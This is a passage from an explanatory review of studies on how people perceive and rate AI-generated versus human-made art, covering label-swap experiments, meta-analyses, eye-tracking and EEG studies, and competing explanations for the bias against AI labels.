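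Chen and colleagues also tested two other possible causes of the difference. One was that people who love old paintings might call every old-looking picture human-made, so they compared each favourite only with pictures that the same people tended to judge alike. The difference was still 19 to 20 points. The other was that people might love famous paintings they already know to be human-made. Among the 4,704 respondents who had seen none of the pictures before, the difference was 22.6 points.

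Each respondent named only one favourite, so the regression compares that picture with all the others. It can't show whether people are also more likely to believe a person made a picture they like moderately than one they like less. Grassini and Koivisto's data suggest that they are, since their participants rated every picture and gave lower liking scores to those they thought more likely to be AI-generated.

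The respondents were readers of one blog who chose to take a long test about AI art, so they were probably more interested in AI than most people. The analysis excluded almost 18% of them, nearly all because they had not named a favourite. The link could well be stronger or weaker among the general public.

The researchers did not preregister the analysis, that is, commit to a method before seeing the data. This is not a serious problem for the main result, because the estimate is about 17 times its standard error, even allowing for variation between pictures, and it barely moved when they changed the method. Results for small groups are less certain. For example, among 63 people who described AI art as their job or greatest passion, the difference was only 7.4 points, with a standard error of 4.8.

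### What people who dislike AI art chose

Respondents also rated AI art "on an artistic level", from 1 (the most negative) to 5 (the most positive). Chen and colleagues compared these ratings with respondents' favourites.

| Opinion of AI art | Favourite was AI-generated | Of these, believed a person made it | Share of the whole group with an AI-generated favourite they thought was human-made |
|---|---|---|---|
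| 1 (most negative) | 47% | 80% | 37% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 41% |
| 3 | 55% | 69% | 38% |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 5 (most positive) | 60% | 56% | 34% |

The people most hostile to AI art were somewhat less likely to choose an AI-generated favourite, but those who did usually thought a person had made it. They were the most accurate of the five groups on the test, with 63.9% of their answers correct, yet they recognised an AI-generated favourite as AI only 20% of the time, compared with 44% for the people who liked AI art most.

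Part of the reason is that the two groups chose different pictures. The AI-generated favourites of the most hostile group also looked human-made to 54% of other respondents, compared with 38% for the favourites of the most positive group. But when Chen and colleagues compared respondents who chose the same AI-generated favourite, hostile respondents were still 8.9 percentage points more likely to believe that a person had made it.

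The 80% figure should be read cautiously because people named their favourite after judging all the pictures. Anyone who hated AI art could therefore avoid choosing a picture they had already identified as AI-generated. Doing so would by itself mean that most of the hostile group's AI-generated favourites were pictures they had mistaken for human-made ones. Respondents also gave their opinion of AI art at the end, so the test itself may have influenced that opinion.

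### Four explanations

Chen and colleagues describe four processes that could connect liking a picture with believing that a person made it. More than one could be at work.

Believing that a person made an image may lead people to like it more. Experiments show that labeling an image as AI-made or human-made can change how people rate it, and viewers' own guesses might do the same. If so, the link should be stronger among people who care more about human authorship. It was indeed strongest among respondents who disliked AI art most (24.8 points) and weakest among those who liked it most (16.6 points).

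People may instead like an image first and take their liking as evidence that a person made it. If they think art needs a mind with feelings and intentions, they may reason that a person must have made a picture that moves them. Chen and colleagues call this the "beauty-is-human" inference. It doesn't require disliking AI, so it could explain why the link remained substantial among people who think highly of AI art. Some respondents reasoned this way openly. One wrote, "i dont feel like ai would be this creative". But only 1.7% of the written explanations mentioned qualities such as beauty, emotion or creativity, while 13.9% mentioned technical clues such as hands or errors. People may also make the inference without noticing it.

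Alternatively, something a viewer sees in the picture may lead them both to like it and to believe a person made it. A sense of intention is a good candidate, because viewers can find it in a human-made or an AI-generated picture. The fixed effects don't rule this out, because they remove what everyone sees in a picture but not what one particular person sees in it.

The last explanation is that people want their answers to be consistent. Someone who has just said that an AI made a picture may feel awkward naming it as their favourite.

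One experiment shows why it is hard to separate these explanations by changing the order of the questions. In *Putting the Art in Artificial* (2018), which predates today's image generators, Chamberlain, Mullin and colleagues showed 65 people 60 images, half of them computer-generated. Some participants, chosen at random, sorted the images into computer-generated and man-made before rating their attractiveness, while others rated them first. People gave lower ratings to images they sorted as computer-generated, and according to Chen and colleagues the order made no difference.

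This result suggests that the link doesn't depend on having to state a belief before giving a rating. But viewers can silently guess a picture's source while rating it, or decide how much they like it while guessing its source, so the order of their answers may not match the order of their thoughts. A wish to be consistent would also produce a link in either order. And with only 65 people split between the two orders, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

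Chen and colleagues found a similar link in an experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, in which 230 people rated ten poems and, after rating each one, guessed whether a person or an AI wrote it. For each additional point they gave a poem on a seven-point quality scale, participants were 11.5 percentage points more likely to judge it human-written. They rated the AI-generated poems higher than the human ones (5.30 versus 4.18) and judged them human-written more often.

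In the same experiment, people rated poems they believed to be human-written 0.89 points higher than poems they believed to be AI-generated. In other groups, participants told that named poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than participants told that an AI had. If a guess affects people as much as a label does, belief could explain most of the 0.89-point gap. That seems unlikely, because a person who only suspects AI should react less strongly than one who has been told. The label also named well-known poets, so some of its effect may come from their reputation.

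*Eyes can tell* (Zhou and Kawabata, 2023) did not find the usual link between liking an image and believing a person made it. In the experiment, 34 Japanese students rated 20 human-made and 20 AI-generated landscape paintings, and guessed the source of each only after rating them all. They did not rate the paintings they thought were human-made as more beautiful or more likable.

The timing of the instructions may explain this. Zhou and Kawabata did not mention AI until the students had finished rating, whereas participants in the poetry experiment read on the consent page that it was about perceptions of authorship. If beliefs about AI change how much people like a work, the link should be weak or absent when nobody is thinking about AI during the ratings, as was probably true of these students. If people use their liking as evidence of who made a work, the students should still have guessed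 that a person made the paintings they had rated highly, but they did not. Wanting to be consistent may also have had little effect, because after 40 ratings the students probably could not remember how they had rated each painting. But this is a small experiment with one kind of painting, so it is only weak evidence against results from thousands of respondents.

The students did look longer at paintings they later judged human-made, by a third of a second out of about 14 seconds. Zhou and Kawabata interpret this as an implicit bias against AI art. It could equally mean that people are more likely to judge a painting human-made if it has held their attention. Two other measures of eye movement showed no difference.

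### An experiment that could separate them

To test whether people treat liking a picture as evidence that a person made it, Chen and colleagues propose changing how much people enjoy the picture without changing the picture itself. The idea comes from psychology experiments in which people in a good mood said they were more satisfied with their lives, but the effect faded when somebody pointed out what had caused the mood.

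Researchers could, for instance, play pleasant music while people look at pictures, and remind half of them that the music may be affecting how they feel. If viewers treat their pleasure as evidence that a person made the picture, those who get the reminder should rely on that pleasure less, and the link between liking a picture and believing a person made it should weaken. If the belief comes first and makes viewers like the picture more, the reminder should have little effect.

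The reminder could also distract people or change their guesses directly. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a control group that gets a comparable task without the crucial information, and separate measures of enjoyment and belief. Asking for beliefs on a continuous scale would also help, since a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how sure people are.

Researchers could run a simpler experiment by telling half the participants that AI is involved before they rate the pictures and the other half afterwards, then asking everyone to guess whether a person or AI made each one. If liking were linked to these guesses only in the first group, that would suggest that beliefs about AI affect liking. An equally strong link in both groups would point towards one of the other explanations. This experiment would have been easier in 2018, when few people expected a picture to be machine-made. Many viewers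 now suspect AI without any prompting, so researchers would also need to ask participants afterwards whether they had suspected it.

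## How much an AI label lowers the rating of the same image

In label-swap experiments, researchers randomly assign the label each viewer sees, so viewers don't have to guess who made a picture. Horton and colleagues ran an early one in 2017, five years before DALL·E 2.

### How a label swap works

Horton and colleagues needed images that could plausibly carry either label, because participants might not believe a false label if the source was obvious. They took 14 lesser-known works by artists such as Andy Warhol and Paul Gauguin, and 14 AI-generated images in the same artists' styles. In a pilot study, 105 people guessed the source of each image on a scale from 1 (definitely human-made) to 6 (definitely AI-made). Their guesses averaged 2.60 for the human-made images and 2.65 for the AI-generated ones, so people could not tell them apart and thought most of them were human-made.

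The researchers then arranged the images in pairs of similar style. For each of the 119 participants, they randomly labeled one image in every pair as AI-made and the other as human-made. Participants saw the images in random order and rated each on eight qualities, from 1 to 7. The researchers averaged each person's ratings under each label and subtracted one average from the other. Across many participants, each image appears about equally often under both labels, so differences in quality between the images largely cancel out.

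| Quality | Drop with an AI label (points) | d, within participants |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Skilful | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Complex | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Colourful | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Emotional | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Liking | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Inspiring | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Bright | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| All eight combined | 0.18 | 0.51 |

The label had the largest effect on how expensive and skilful the images seemed. It lowered liking by only about an eighth of a point. More than 70% of participants said they could not have told the two kinds of image apart without the labels.

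The within-participants design makes these values of d look large, because people marked down AI-labelled images fairly consistently, though not by much. Ratings in the pilot study had a standard deviation of 1.21. If ratings in the experiment varied as much, a between-participants calculation would give d = 0.10 for the drop in liking and d = 0.37 for the drop in expensiveness.

### How comparison raises the rating of human work

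In a second experiment, in 2018, Horton and colleagues split 415 people into three groups. One group saw 28 images without labels, another saw the same images all labelled as AI-made, and a third was told that some were AI-made but not which ones. The group that saw AI labels rated the images as less expensive and less skilful than the group that saw no labels did, but the two groups' ratings of colourfulness and complexity did not differ significantly. People who saw AI labels were also less likely to call the images art, although 87% of them still accepted the vast majority as art.

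The group that knew only that some images were AI-made also rated them as less skilful than the group without labels did, but was no less willing to call them art. Viewers who know that AI images are in circulation may therefore see less skill even in unlabelled pictures.

The next experiments tested how an AI label on one picture affects how people judge the picture beside it. Horton and colleagues showed people two paintings and described both as physical works for sale at a private gallery, with invented catalogue details, so that nobody would assume the AI-made one was a digital file. In the larger of the two experiments, 789 people rated how creative, novel, likable and suitable for a gallery each painting was, and estimated how long it had taken to make. The averages below are all for the same second painting.

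| Label on the first painting | Label on the second painting | Creativity of the second | Estimated hours to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 4.62 | 36 |
| AI | Human | 4.85 | 33 |
| Human | AI | 4.24 | 18 |

When the first painting had a human label, an AI label on the second lowered its creativity score by 0.38 points (d of about 0.3, judging by the standard errors), halved its estimated working time and cut its estimated value by about a quarter. A second painting with a human label scored 0.23 points higher if the first had an AI label rather than a human one. The last two rows differ by 0.61 points, and more than a third of that gap comes from higher ratings for the human-labeled painting.

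Horton and colleagues found a similar increase, of 0.19 points, in a representative sample of 709 Americans who saw pairs drawn from all 28 images. An artist who exhibits beside AI-made work might therefore seem slightly more creative. The evidence that the artist could also charge more is weak, because the increase in estimated value was not statistically significant in either experiment.

A last experiment, in 2023, tested work that a person and an AI had supposedly made together. The 527 participants first saw a painting with either a human or an AI label, followed by one that an artist called Avery Taylor had supposedly made with an AI program. They rated the joint work 0.58 points less creative than a human-labelled painting and 0.46 points more creative than an AI-labelled one. Participants who had first seen an AI-labelled painting credited Taylor with 54% of the joint work, compared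 with 37% among those who had first seen a human-labelled one.

In this experiment, an AI label reduced the estimated value of the first painting by 62%, far more than the quarter in the earlier one. Average price estimates are unstable because a few very high answers can shift them a lot. The label lowered estimates in both experiments, but neither percentage predicts well how much an AI label would change a real price.

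### What the pooled art studies show

Alwin de Rooij of Tilburg University combined many label experiments in the meta-analysis *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, published online in November 2025. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to more precise ones. De Rooij searched for experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024, according to *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026). Each experiment compared art that participants believed to be AI-made with art that had a human label or no label.

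De Rooij sorted the outcomes into three groups, following a model of aesthetic experience known as the Aesthetic Triad.

| Group | Examples of what people judged | Studies | Effect sizes | Average drop with an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Colour, shape, spatial relationships | 6 | 16 | Small |
| Feeling and valuation | Liking, beauty, awe | 27 | 94 | Small |
| Meaning | Intent, skill, creativity, profundity | 26 | 49 | Moderate |

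All three averages are statistically significant. A d of about 0.2 counts as small, and about 0.5 as moderate. The groups contain 159 effect sizes, but Dolan reports 191 without explaining the other 32.

The pattern matches Horton and colleagues' results, in which the AI label lowered ratings of skill more than ratings of liking. Including studies with unlabelled art probably makes the average effects smaller, because an AI label changes little for viewers who already suspected AI.

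### Whether labels change what people see

The perception group has the least evidence, with only six studies. De Rooij told Dolan that the bias sometimes extends to judgements of how colourful or vivid an image looks. People may actually see duller colours, or they may give lower scores on every scale to a picture they have already marked down. In Horton and colleagues' first experiment, the eight ratings were so closely related that the researchers could treat them as one score. The effect on colourfulness was no longer significant in the next two experiments, which relied less on back-to-back comparison.

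Measuring brain activity and eye movements could help because neither relies on what people choose to report. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded both while 30 people viewed AI-generated and real faces with an AI label, a human label or no label.

Labelled faces produced a stronger early response associated with attention and unexpected events, whether or not the label was correct. Participants' eyes also stopped more often, and for less time, when a face had a label. But the late response that researchers use to measure emotional engagement did not differ between conditions.

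Falsely labelled faces also produced a stronger response of a kind associated with reconsidering what one is looking at. Mitrevska and colleagues had run an online study to find AI-generated faces that people reliably recognise as artificial, so participants may have noticed that some labels were wrong. If so, this response is limited as evidence about labels on images whose origin people cannot identify.

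Finding no emotional difference is only weak evidence that labels don't affect feelings, because 30 people are too few to rule out a small effect. Labels may also affect responses to paintings differently than responses to faces. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research that found labels changed brain responses to paintings.

### Where the pooled studies differ from one another

The size of the bias varies a lot between studies. De Rooij found that it was related to the participants' age, the style of the art, the source of the images and the setting. The bias was stronger among older participants, and stronger in online experiments than in laboratories or galleries. It was smaller for pictures of recognisable things than for abstract art when people judged meaning, but larger in their emotional responses.

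Even after de Rooij accounted for such differences, the studies' results varied more than chance would explain. De Rooij therefore doubts that the bias is a fixed feature of how people respond to art, and told Dolan that it nearly disappears in some settings.

De Rooij suggests that the age pattern may reflect a generational shift. It may also reflect the setting, because laboratories often recruit students while online samples tend to be older. Comparing studies can't easily separate age from setting. An experiment that showed the same labels to younger and older people, both online and in a gallery, would give a clearer answer.

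Online studies may also find more bias because the label is one of the few things on the screen, while gallery visitors also see the room, the other works and the physical surface of the picture. But seeing art in person does not always remove the effect, since Chen and colleagues also cite a label effect on ratings of abstract paintings at an art fair.

De Rooij's more basic objection is that many of the experiments present AI as an autonomous artist, while artists who use AI usually treat it as a material to work with. A label that suggests a machine has replaced the artist may provoke a stronger reaction than an accurate description would. Horton and colleagues' experiment on joint work is open to the same objection, because it described Avery Taylor's program as "capable of imagining and painting entirely of its own accord". Participants might have marked the joint painting down less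 if they had read that Taylor used AI to try out compositions.

The objection applies less to images that someone makes with a short prompt and posts unchanged. The software produced nearly everything visible in them, so "made by AI" is a fair description.

### AI labels on other products and services

A wider meta-analysis of consumers' responses to AI gives some support to the point about autonomy. It combines 440 effect sizes from 172 studies with about 76,000 participants, in articles published between 2002 and 2023. In studies where the AI acted largely on its own, people responded 0.28 standard deviations less favourably to it than to a human. Where the AI had limited autonomy, the difference was 0.05 and not statistically significant.

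Most of this evidence is about areas such as management, finance, healthcare and law rather than images, and about 90% of the effect sizes come from studies in which participants only read text. The average is still a useful comparison for the art studies. Overall, people rated AI 0.21 standard deviations lower than a human (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.29).

That interval describes the uncertainty about the average. A prediction interval estimates where the true effect in a new study is likely to fall, and here it runs from d = −1.20, a very large penalty for AI, to d = 0.78, a large advantage. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, about a third of them favour AI. So people can have a strong aversion to AI in one setting and a clear preference for it in another, even though the average penalty is small.

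The penalty was twice as large when participants saw both an AI and a human option (d = 0.38) as when they saw only one (d = 0.19). Horton and colleagues' argument about comparison would predict this, but some of the difference could come from how researchers calculate d for the two designs.

The average age of a study's participants had no detectable relation to the size of the penalty. This is compatible with de Rooij's finding, because older people could be more critical of AI art without being more critical of an AI financial adviser, for example. But it is a reason not to assume that young people view AI more favourably in general.

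The penalty was also smaller in studies from 2020 onwards (0.12) than in those from 2015 to 2019 (0.42). Newer experiments on paintings do not show a similar decline.

### Experiments with newer images

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, made 200 paintings with the generator Gemini 3 Pro Image. They kept 94 that people could not reliably identify as AI-generated when each was shown beside a human-made painting. Every painting in their three experiments was AI-generated, including those labeled as human-made.

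In the first experiment, 65 people saw pairs of paintings with similar subjects and styles. One was labeled human-made and the other AI-generated, and which painting got which label varied between participants. On a seven-point scale, liking averaged 5.29 under the human label and 4.87 under the AI label. This 0.42-point gap is more than three times the drop in liking that Horton and colleagues found in 2017.

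Wang and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.42, but their calculation leaves out stable differences between people and between paintings. Including these differences gives d = 0.34. The researchers acknowledge that placing the labels side by side probably also made participants think about them more.

The second experiment tested whether the effect depends on how people look at a painting. One group of students saw each painting for half a second while remembering a four-digit number, then had to rate it immediately. Another group looked for at least five seconds and was told to think about the painting's form, deeper significance and "intended creative meaning". Both groups had to click on the label before seeing the painting, so nobody could miss it. The AI label lowered liking by 0.11 points in the hurried group and 0.45 points in the unhurried group.

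Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias arises mainly when people reflect on a picture, rather than in their immediate reaction to it. The result fits that conclusion, but the two groups differed in viewing time, mental workload and instructions. Asking people to consider what a painting was intended to mean may make them rate it lower if they think a machine made it. Testing a group that looked for five seconds without these instructions would show whether viewing time alone widens the gap.

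In the third experiment, short captions reduced the effect of the AI label. Half of the 127 participants saw each painting with only its label, while the others also read about 30 words on its visible features and possible meaning. The captions were the same under both labels and didn't mention the maker. The AI label lowered liking by 0.40 points without a caption and by 0.12 with one. Captions raised the average rating by about half a point for AI-labelled paintings and about a quarter of a point for human-labelled ones, but only the first increase was statistically significant. A gallery could therefore use captions to reduce the penalty without hiding that a painting was made by AI.

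Zhang, Huang and colleagues, in *Will people embrace AI art?*, also used only AI-generated paintings. They asked 60 Chinese students to rate 80 of them from 1 to 9, half with an AI label and half with an invented artist's name. Each painting kept the same label for every participant, so differences between the two sets could have affected the result. To check, they had another 62 people rate the paintings without labels, and the two sets scored almost equally.

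Students rated the paintings labelled as human-made higher on every measure than those labelled as AI-generated. The published effects are d = 0.63 for creativity, 0.73 for liking, 0.81 for delicacy and 0.92 for aesthetic value. These figures appear too high, because they match a formula for comparing two separate groups, but every student rated both sets. The study's test statistics imply within-participants effects of 0.44, 0.51, 0.58 and 0.65 respectively. These are still clear effects, about as large as the one in Horton and colleagues' first experiment.

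These two sets of experiments don't fit de Rooij's general pattern very well. Most of the participants were in their early twenties and did the tasks in a laboratory, and both of these were associated with a weaker bias in the meta-analysis. But almost everyone saw both labels repeatedly, which may have outweighed the effects of age and setting.

An East Carolina University study is consistent with the pooled results on art. According to ECU's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art*, human-made and AI-generated art produced similar emotional responses, but consumers considered the human-made art more valuable and more complex. ECU describes comparing the two kinds of art but doesn't mention switching labels on the same images, so the pictures themselves may account for some of the difference.

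### Studies that find no label effect

*Who made the paintings* (Gu and Li, 2022) found no significant label effect among people without art training. In its first experiment, 106 Chinese adults rated Western-style and Chinese-style paintings, all by human artists. Half read that a system called AlphaART had generated the paintings, and the others read that famous artists had painted them. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they liked the paintings or wanted to buy or collect them.

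The experiment found no significant effect on liking, but with only 53 people in each group, it could easily have missed a small one. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average liking score was six points lower with the AI description for the Western-style paintings and two points lower for the Chinese-style ones. Together, these gaps correspond to a d of about 0.2, the size expected from de Rooij's meta-analysis. A true absence of a negative effect seems more likely for purchases, since people were slightly more willing to buy the paintings described as AI-generated.

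Gu and Li's second experiment had 299 participants. Among those without art training, liking was only two points lower when the image was described as AI-made. Their willingness to buy was almost the same, which is surprising because the other description named famous artists, whose reputation should have widened the gap. Among the students and teachers with art training, liking was 11 points lower with the AI description (d of about 0.6). The difference between the two groups' reactions was barely significant (p = 0.049), so its size is very uncertain.

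Labels can also have little effect when people judge something other than art. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 102 students rated how novel and useful 60 proposed uses for new materials were. Some students saw AI and human labels, but these made no significant difference to the ratings. For usefulness, the data were about five times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one, but for novelty they were less than twice as likely. The proposals were written texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a label would matter as little on a scientific diagram or a product photograph.

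### What size of effect to expect

The table compares the label's effect on liking across several experiments. The values of d are approximate. To make the experiments easier to compare, they divide the effect by a measure of spread based wholly or partly on how much ratings vary between people.

| Experiment and conditions | Drop in liking | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Horton and colleagues, both labels in one session | 0.12 points of 7 | 0.1 |
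| Wang and colleagues, labels side by side | 0.42 points of 7 | 0.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, half-second glance | 0.11 points of 7 | 0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, time to reflect | 0.45 points of 7 | 0.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, with a caption | 0.12 points of 7 | 0.1 |
| Gu and Li, no art training (second experiment) | 2 points of 100 | 0.1 |
| Gu and Li, art training | 11 points of 100 | 0.6 |

An AI label probably lowers ordinary viewers' liking of an image by 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, or between a tenth and almost half a point on a seven-point scale. At 0.3, a random viewer who sees a human label will rate the image higher than one who sees an AI label about 58% of the time. The label probably lowers judgements of skill, creativity and monetary value more, by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations.

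An AI label barely lowers how much people like a picture when they only glance at it, when a caption gives them something to think about, or when they have no art training and see only one kind of label. The effect is probably largest when people see AI and human labels together and have time to compare them.

Even then, what a picture shows can matter more than its label. In Wang and colleagues' first experiment, people rated pictures of recognisable things 0.84 points higher than abstract ones, about twice the effect of the label.

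## Why the label matters and to whom

When an AI label lowers a picture's rating, it must change what viewers believe, feel or look for. Zhang and colleagues, at East China Normal University in Shanghai, ran two pilot studies to select AI-generated paintings and collect ratings without labels, followed by five experiments. Four of the experiments tested possible causes of the label effect: a negative attitude to AI, a belief that AI puts in little effort, a sense of threat, and less attention to the emotion in AI-labelled work. Other researchers have studied beliefs about creativity, the time viewers spend thinking, and familiarity with AI.

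### Effort and story

People often judge quality by how much work they think something took, a habit psychologists call the effort heuristic. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) tested whether it could help explain the label effect. They took 30 pictures from the AI art site Artbreeder and randomly labelled each one as human-created or AI-created for each participant. In the second of their two studies, 148 people rated every picture on nine qualities, including how much effort it seemed to have taken and how easily they could imagine a story in it. All nine ratings were higher with the human label. On five-point scales, that label raised ratings by 0.24 points for liking, 0.23 for beauty, 0.37 for profundity and 0.52 for worth.

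Perceived effort and story changed the label's effect on liking and beauty in opposite directions. The table shows how much liking and beauty ratings rose with each extra point for effort or story, calculated from the coefficients of the study's final model.

| | Liking, AI label | Liking, human label | Beauty, AI label | Beauty, human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more point for effort | +0.11 | +0.23 | +0.14 | +0.24 |
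| One more point for story | +0.23 | +0.14 | +0.24 | +0.16 |

Viewers liked pictures more when they saw more effort or a story in them. The link with effort was stronger when they thought a person had made the picture, and the link with story was stronger when they thought an AI had. Bellaiche and colleagues suggest that the effort heuristic may apply only to human work, but they also found a smaller link between effort and liking for AI-labelled pictures. In the final model, neither effort nor story reliably changed the label's effect on ratings of profundity or worth.

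Participants gave all of these ratings themselves, so the study can't show that effort or story caused the liking. Someone who already likes a picture may rate it highly on everything. In the model, people also generally liked AI-labelled pictures slightly more than human-labelled ones with equal ratings for effort, story, emotion and personal meaning. This is weak evidence of a hidden preference for AI, because the AI label lowers those other ratings. An AI-labelled picture that still matches a human-labelled one on all of them is probably one the viewer found better to begin with.

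Zhang and colleagues tried to directly change how much effort people thought an AI put into its paintings. They told 60 students about SuperPainter, a fictional AI system that had taken four years and 500 million yuan to develop and needed 30 to 40 minutes for each painting. The students then rated 78 paintings labelled as made by human artists, ordinary AI or SuperPainter. The students thought SuperPainter put in more effort than ordinary AI but less than people, and their ratings of creativity, aesthetic value and delicacy followed the same order. But they did not like SuperPainter's pictures significantly more than ordinary AI's.

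That description could have raised ratings for reasons other than effort, because an expensive system that differs from everything else on the market also sounds better. A cleaner test would describe the same system to everyone and vary only how long it took to make each picture. Even then, viewers might not count a computer's running time as effort.

There is better experimental evidence that a story or meaning reduces the label effect. Wang and colleagues' short captions did so mainly by raising the ratings of AI-labelled work. This fits the pattern in the table, because viewers may assume that a human-made picture means something even without an explanation.

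### Belief that only people are creative

An AI label may matter more to people who think only humans can be creative. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) tested this in four experiments totalling 1,708 participants. The experiments covered music as well as paintings, according to UBC News' *People dislike AI art because it threatens their humanity* (2023). People liked the same work less when it had an AI label. They also found it less creative and felt less awe, and both effects were stronger among those who believed more firmly that creativity is uniquely human.

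Millet and colleagues propose that the label makes a work seem less creative, which then reduces awe. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes a similar chain in another study. People who thought a work was AI-generated found it less vast and felt less need to adjust their thinking to take it in. They felt less awe and, through it, less empathy. Statistical models can show that ratings fit such a chain, but they can't establish the order of events. The lack of awe may come first and lead a viewer to conclude that the work isn't very creative.

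The researchers' broader interpretation is that AI art threatens people's view of humans as special, and that people rate it lower to protect that view. The stronger effect among believers in human uniqueness is consistent with this, but it also has a simpler explanation. If someone thinks only people can be creative, a low creativity score for a machine's painting follows from their definition of the word, whether or not they feel threatened. To test the defensive explanation, researchers would have to change how threatened people feel without changing their definition of creativity.

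Beliefs about an AI system's mind may also affect how people evaluate its art. In online experiments with 448 people, *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (Lima, Zhunis and colleagues, 2021) found signs that judging a system's lack of mind first could influence these evaluations. Questionnaires that ask about AI before showing the pictures may therefore change the ratings.

### Attitudes and familiarity

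People who think well of AI in general tend to show a smaller label effect. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, 60 students answered 12 questions about AI, such as whether it "will make this world a better place", and then rated labelled paintings. Students with more favourable attitudes showed a smaller gap between their ratings for the two labels on all four measures. Bellaiche and colleagues found the same for profundity and worth. For liking and beauty, the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for viewers' other ratings. Both teams asked about AI before showing the pictures, which may have encouraged people to rate them in line with the opinions they had just given.

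Few other traits clearly change how people respond to the label. Bellaiche and colleagues found that the label effect did not depend on empathy, age or a belief that people can develop their creativity. People who were more open to new experiences showed a smaller effect when rating beauty, but not on the three other main ratings.

If unfamiliarity caused the aversion, it should fade as AI pictures become more common. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) offer some evidence on this in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*. They randomly divided 470 people in the United States into three groups. People in two of the groups each saw one of the same three Midjourney pictures, which was described to one group as the work of a human artist and to the other as AI-generated. The control group saw no picture.

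Appreciation, a score combining ratings of beauty and of being moved, averaged 4.93 out of 7 with the human description and 4.32 with the AI one (d = 0.47). This difference is large for an experiment in which each participant saw only one of the two labels. However, the descriptions included more than a label, since one group read the human artist's name, birth year and degree from Dartmouth College, while the other read a short explanation of generative AI.

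The difference did not depend on whether people had used generative AI before. Seeing one AI-labelled picture also did not significantly change views of AI's mental abilities, its status as an artist, the threat it poses or the appeal of a career in art. The experiment could have missed small changes, because it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.29 and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

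People who appreciated their AI-labelled picture more were also more willing to accept AI as an artist (r = 0.49). This link was almost absent among those who thought a person had made the picture. Malecki and colleagues suggest that AI art may change minds only if people enjoy it. It is equally possible that people who already accept AI as an artist find it easier to enjoy the picture. Showing people AI-labelled art every week for several months would test the effect of familiarity much better than showing them a single picture.

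### Attention and reflection

Zhang and colleagues suspected that viewers look for less emotion in a picture if they think a machine made it. In a study of 85 students, they asked some to concentrate on the feelings and story in each painting and the others to concentrate on technique. The instructions failed, as the two groups reported paying about equal attention to emotion. But students in both groups said they paid more attention to emotion in paintings labelled as human-made than in those labelled as AI-made (d = 0.59). They also reported stronger positive emotions in response to the human-labelled paintings and stronger negative emotions in response to the AI-labelled ones.

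In a further, unplanned analysis, greater attention to emotion accounted for part of the human label's advantage. Without the intended manipulation, this is only a correlation, and people may pay more attention to a painting because they enjoy it.

Wang and colleagues theorize that the label starts to matter when viewers try to work out what an image means. They draw on a psychological model in which people like art for two reasons. A clear, familiar image gives immediate pleasure because it is easy to take in. Interest comes later, if the viewer works at something puzzling and manages to make sense of it. An AI label might block this second process, because there seems little point in searching for an intention that isn't there.

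Their comparison of hurried and unhurried viewers fits this theory. People who had half a second to look rated AI-labelled paintings 5.27 on average, while people who had time to reflect rated them 4.79. Average ratings for human-labelled paintings fell much less, from 5.39 to 5.24. The researchers did not measure whether viewers looked for an intention or failed to find one, so that part of the explanation is untested.

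The caption experiment was a more direct test because participants rated interest and first-impression pleasure separately. Captions raised interest by 0.56 points but had no significant effect on pleasure, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that captions work by helping people find meaning. But when they compared the two directly, they could not reliably tell whether interest or pleasure contributed more to how much people liked AI-labelled paintings. The AI label also lowered first-impression pleasure by 0.24 points when there were no captions, which does not fit well with a theory that attributes most of the effect to later reflection. However, participants gave this rating after looking for at least five seconds, so they may have misremembered their first reaction.

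Mitrevska and colleagues recorded people's brain activity as they looked at faces, some of which had false labels. This let the researchers look separately for a response to having a label and a response to having a wrong one. They link the response to having a label to an early signal associated with attention, 0.2 to 0.35 seconds after a face appeared. They link the response to a wrong label to a signal associated with revising a first interpretation, at 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

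The evidence for this sequence is weak. The early response was clearest for correct labels, at 0.19 microvolts (95% interval −0.03 to 0.40), and was 0.17 microvolts for false labels (95% interval −0.02 to 0.36). Both intervals include zero. The researchers compared each kind of label with no label, but did not compare the two kinds with each other, so they did not directly test whether a label's correctness matters.

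Another problem is that the labels were in the bottom right corner of the image, so people had to move their eyes away from the centre of the face to read them. Many viewers probably hadn't read the words when the early signal began, so that signal may be a response to a white box on the screen. Even for the second response, viewers had only half a second to find the label, read it and compare it with the face.

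The eye movements are stronger evidence that labels change how people look at a picture. Labels made each pause of the eyes about 5% shorter and increased the number of pauses by about 4% on AI-generated faces, but hardly at all on real ones. Viewers may have been checking suspicious faces against the label. The viewers didn't rate how much they liked the faces, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of these responses are related to the lower ratings in other studies.

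### Concern for artists

Some people may object to how companies make and use image generators but have nothing against an AI-labelled picture itself. Zhang and colleagues tested one such concern, the loss of artists' jobs. They asked 120 students to judge 40 pairs of paintings for an illustration company. In each pair, one painting was labelled as the work of the company's employees and the other as AI-made. Half the students read that the company might buy the AI system to reduce its artists' workload, and the other half read that it might use the system to replace some of the artists.

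Both groups chose the human-labelled paintings more often. The students who had read about job losses chose them much more often, with a difference of d = 1.26 for the painting they preferred and 0.48 for the one they found more aesthetic. Since both groups saw the same pictures and labels, this shows that concern about AI's effects can change which picture people say they prefer.

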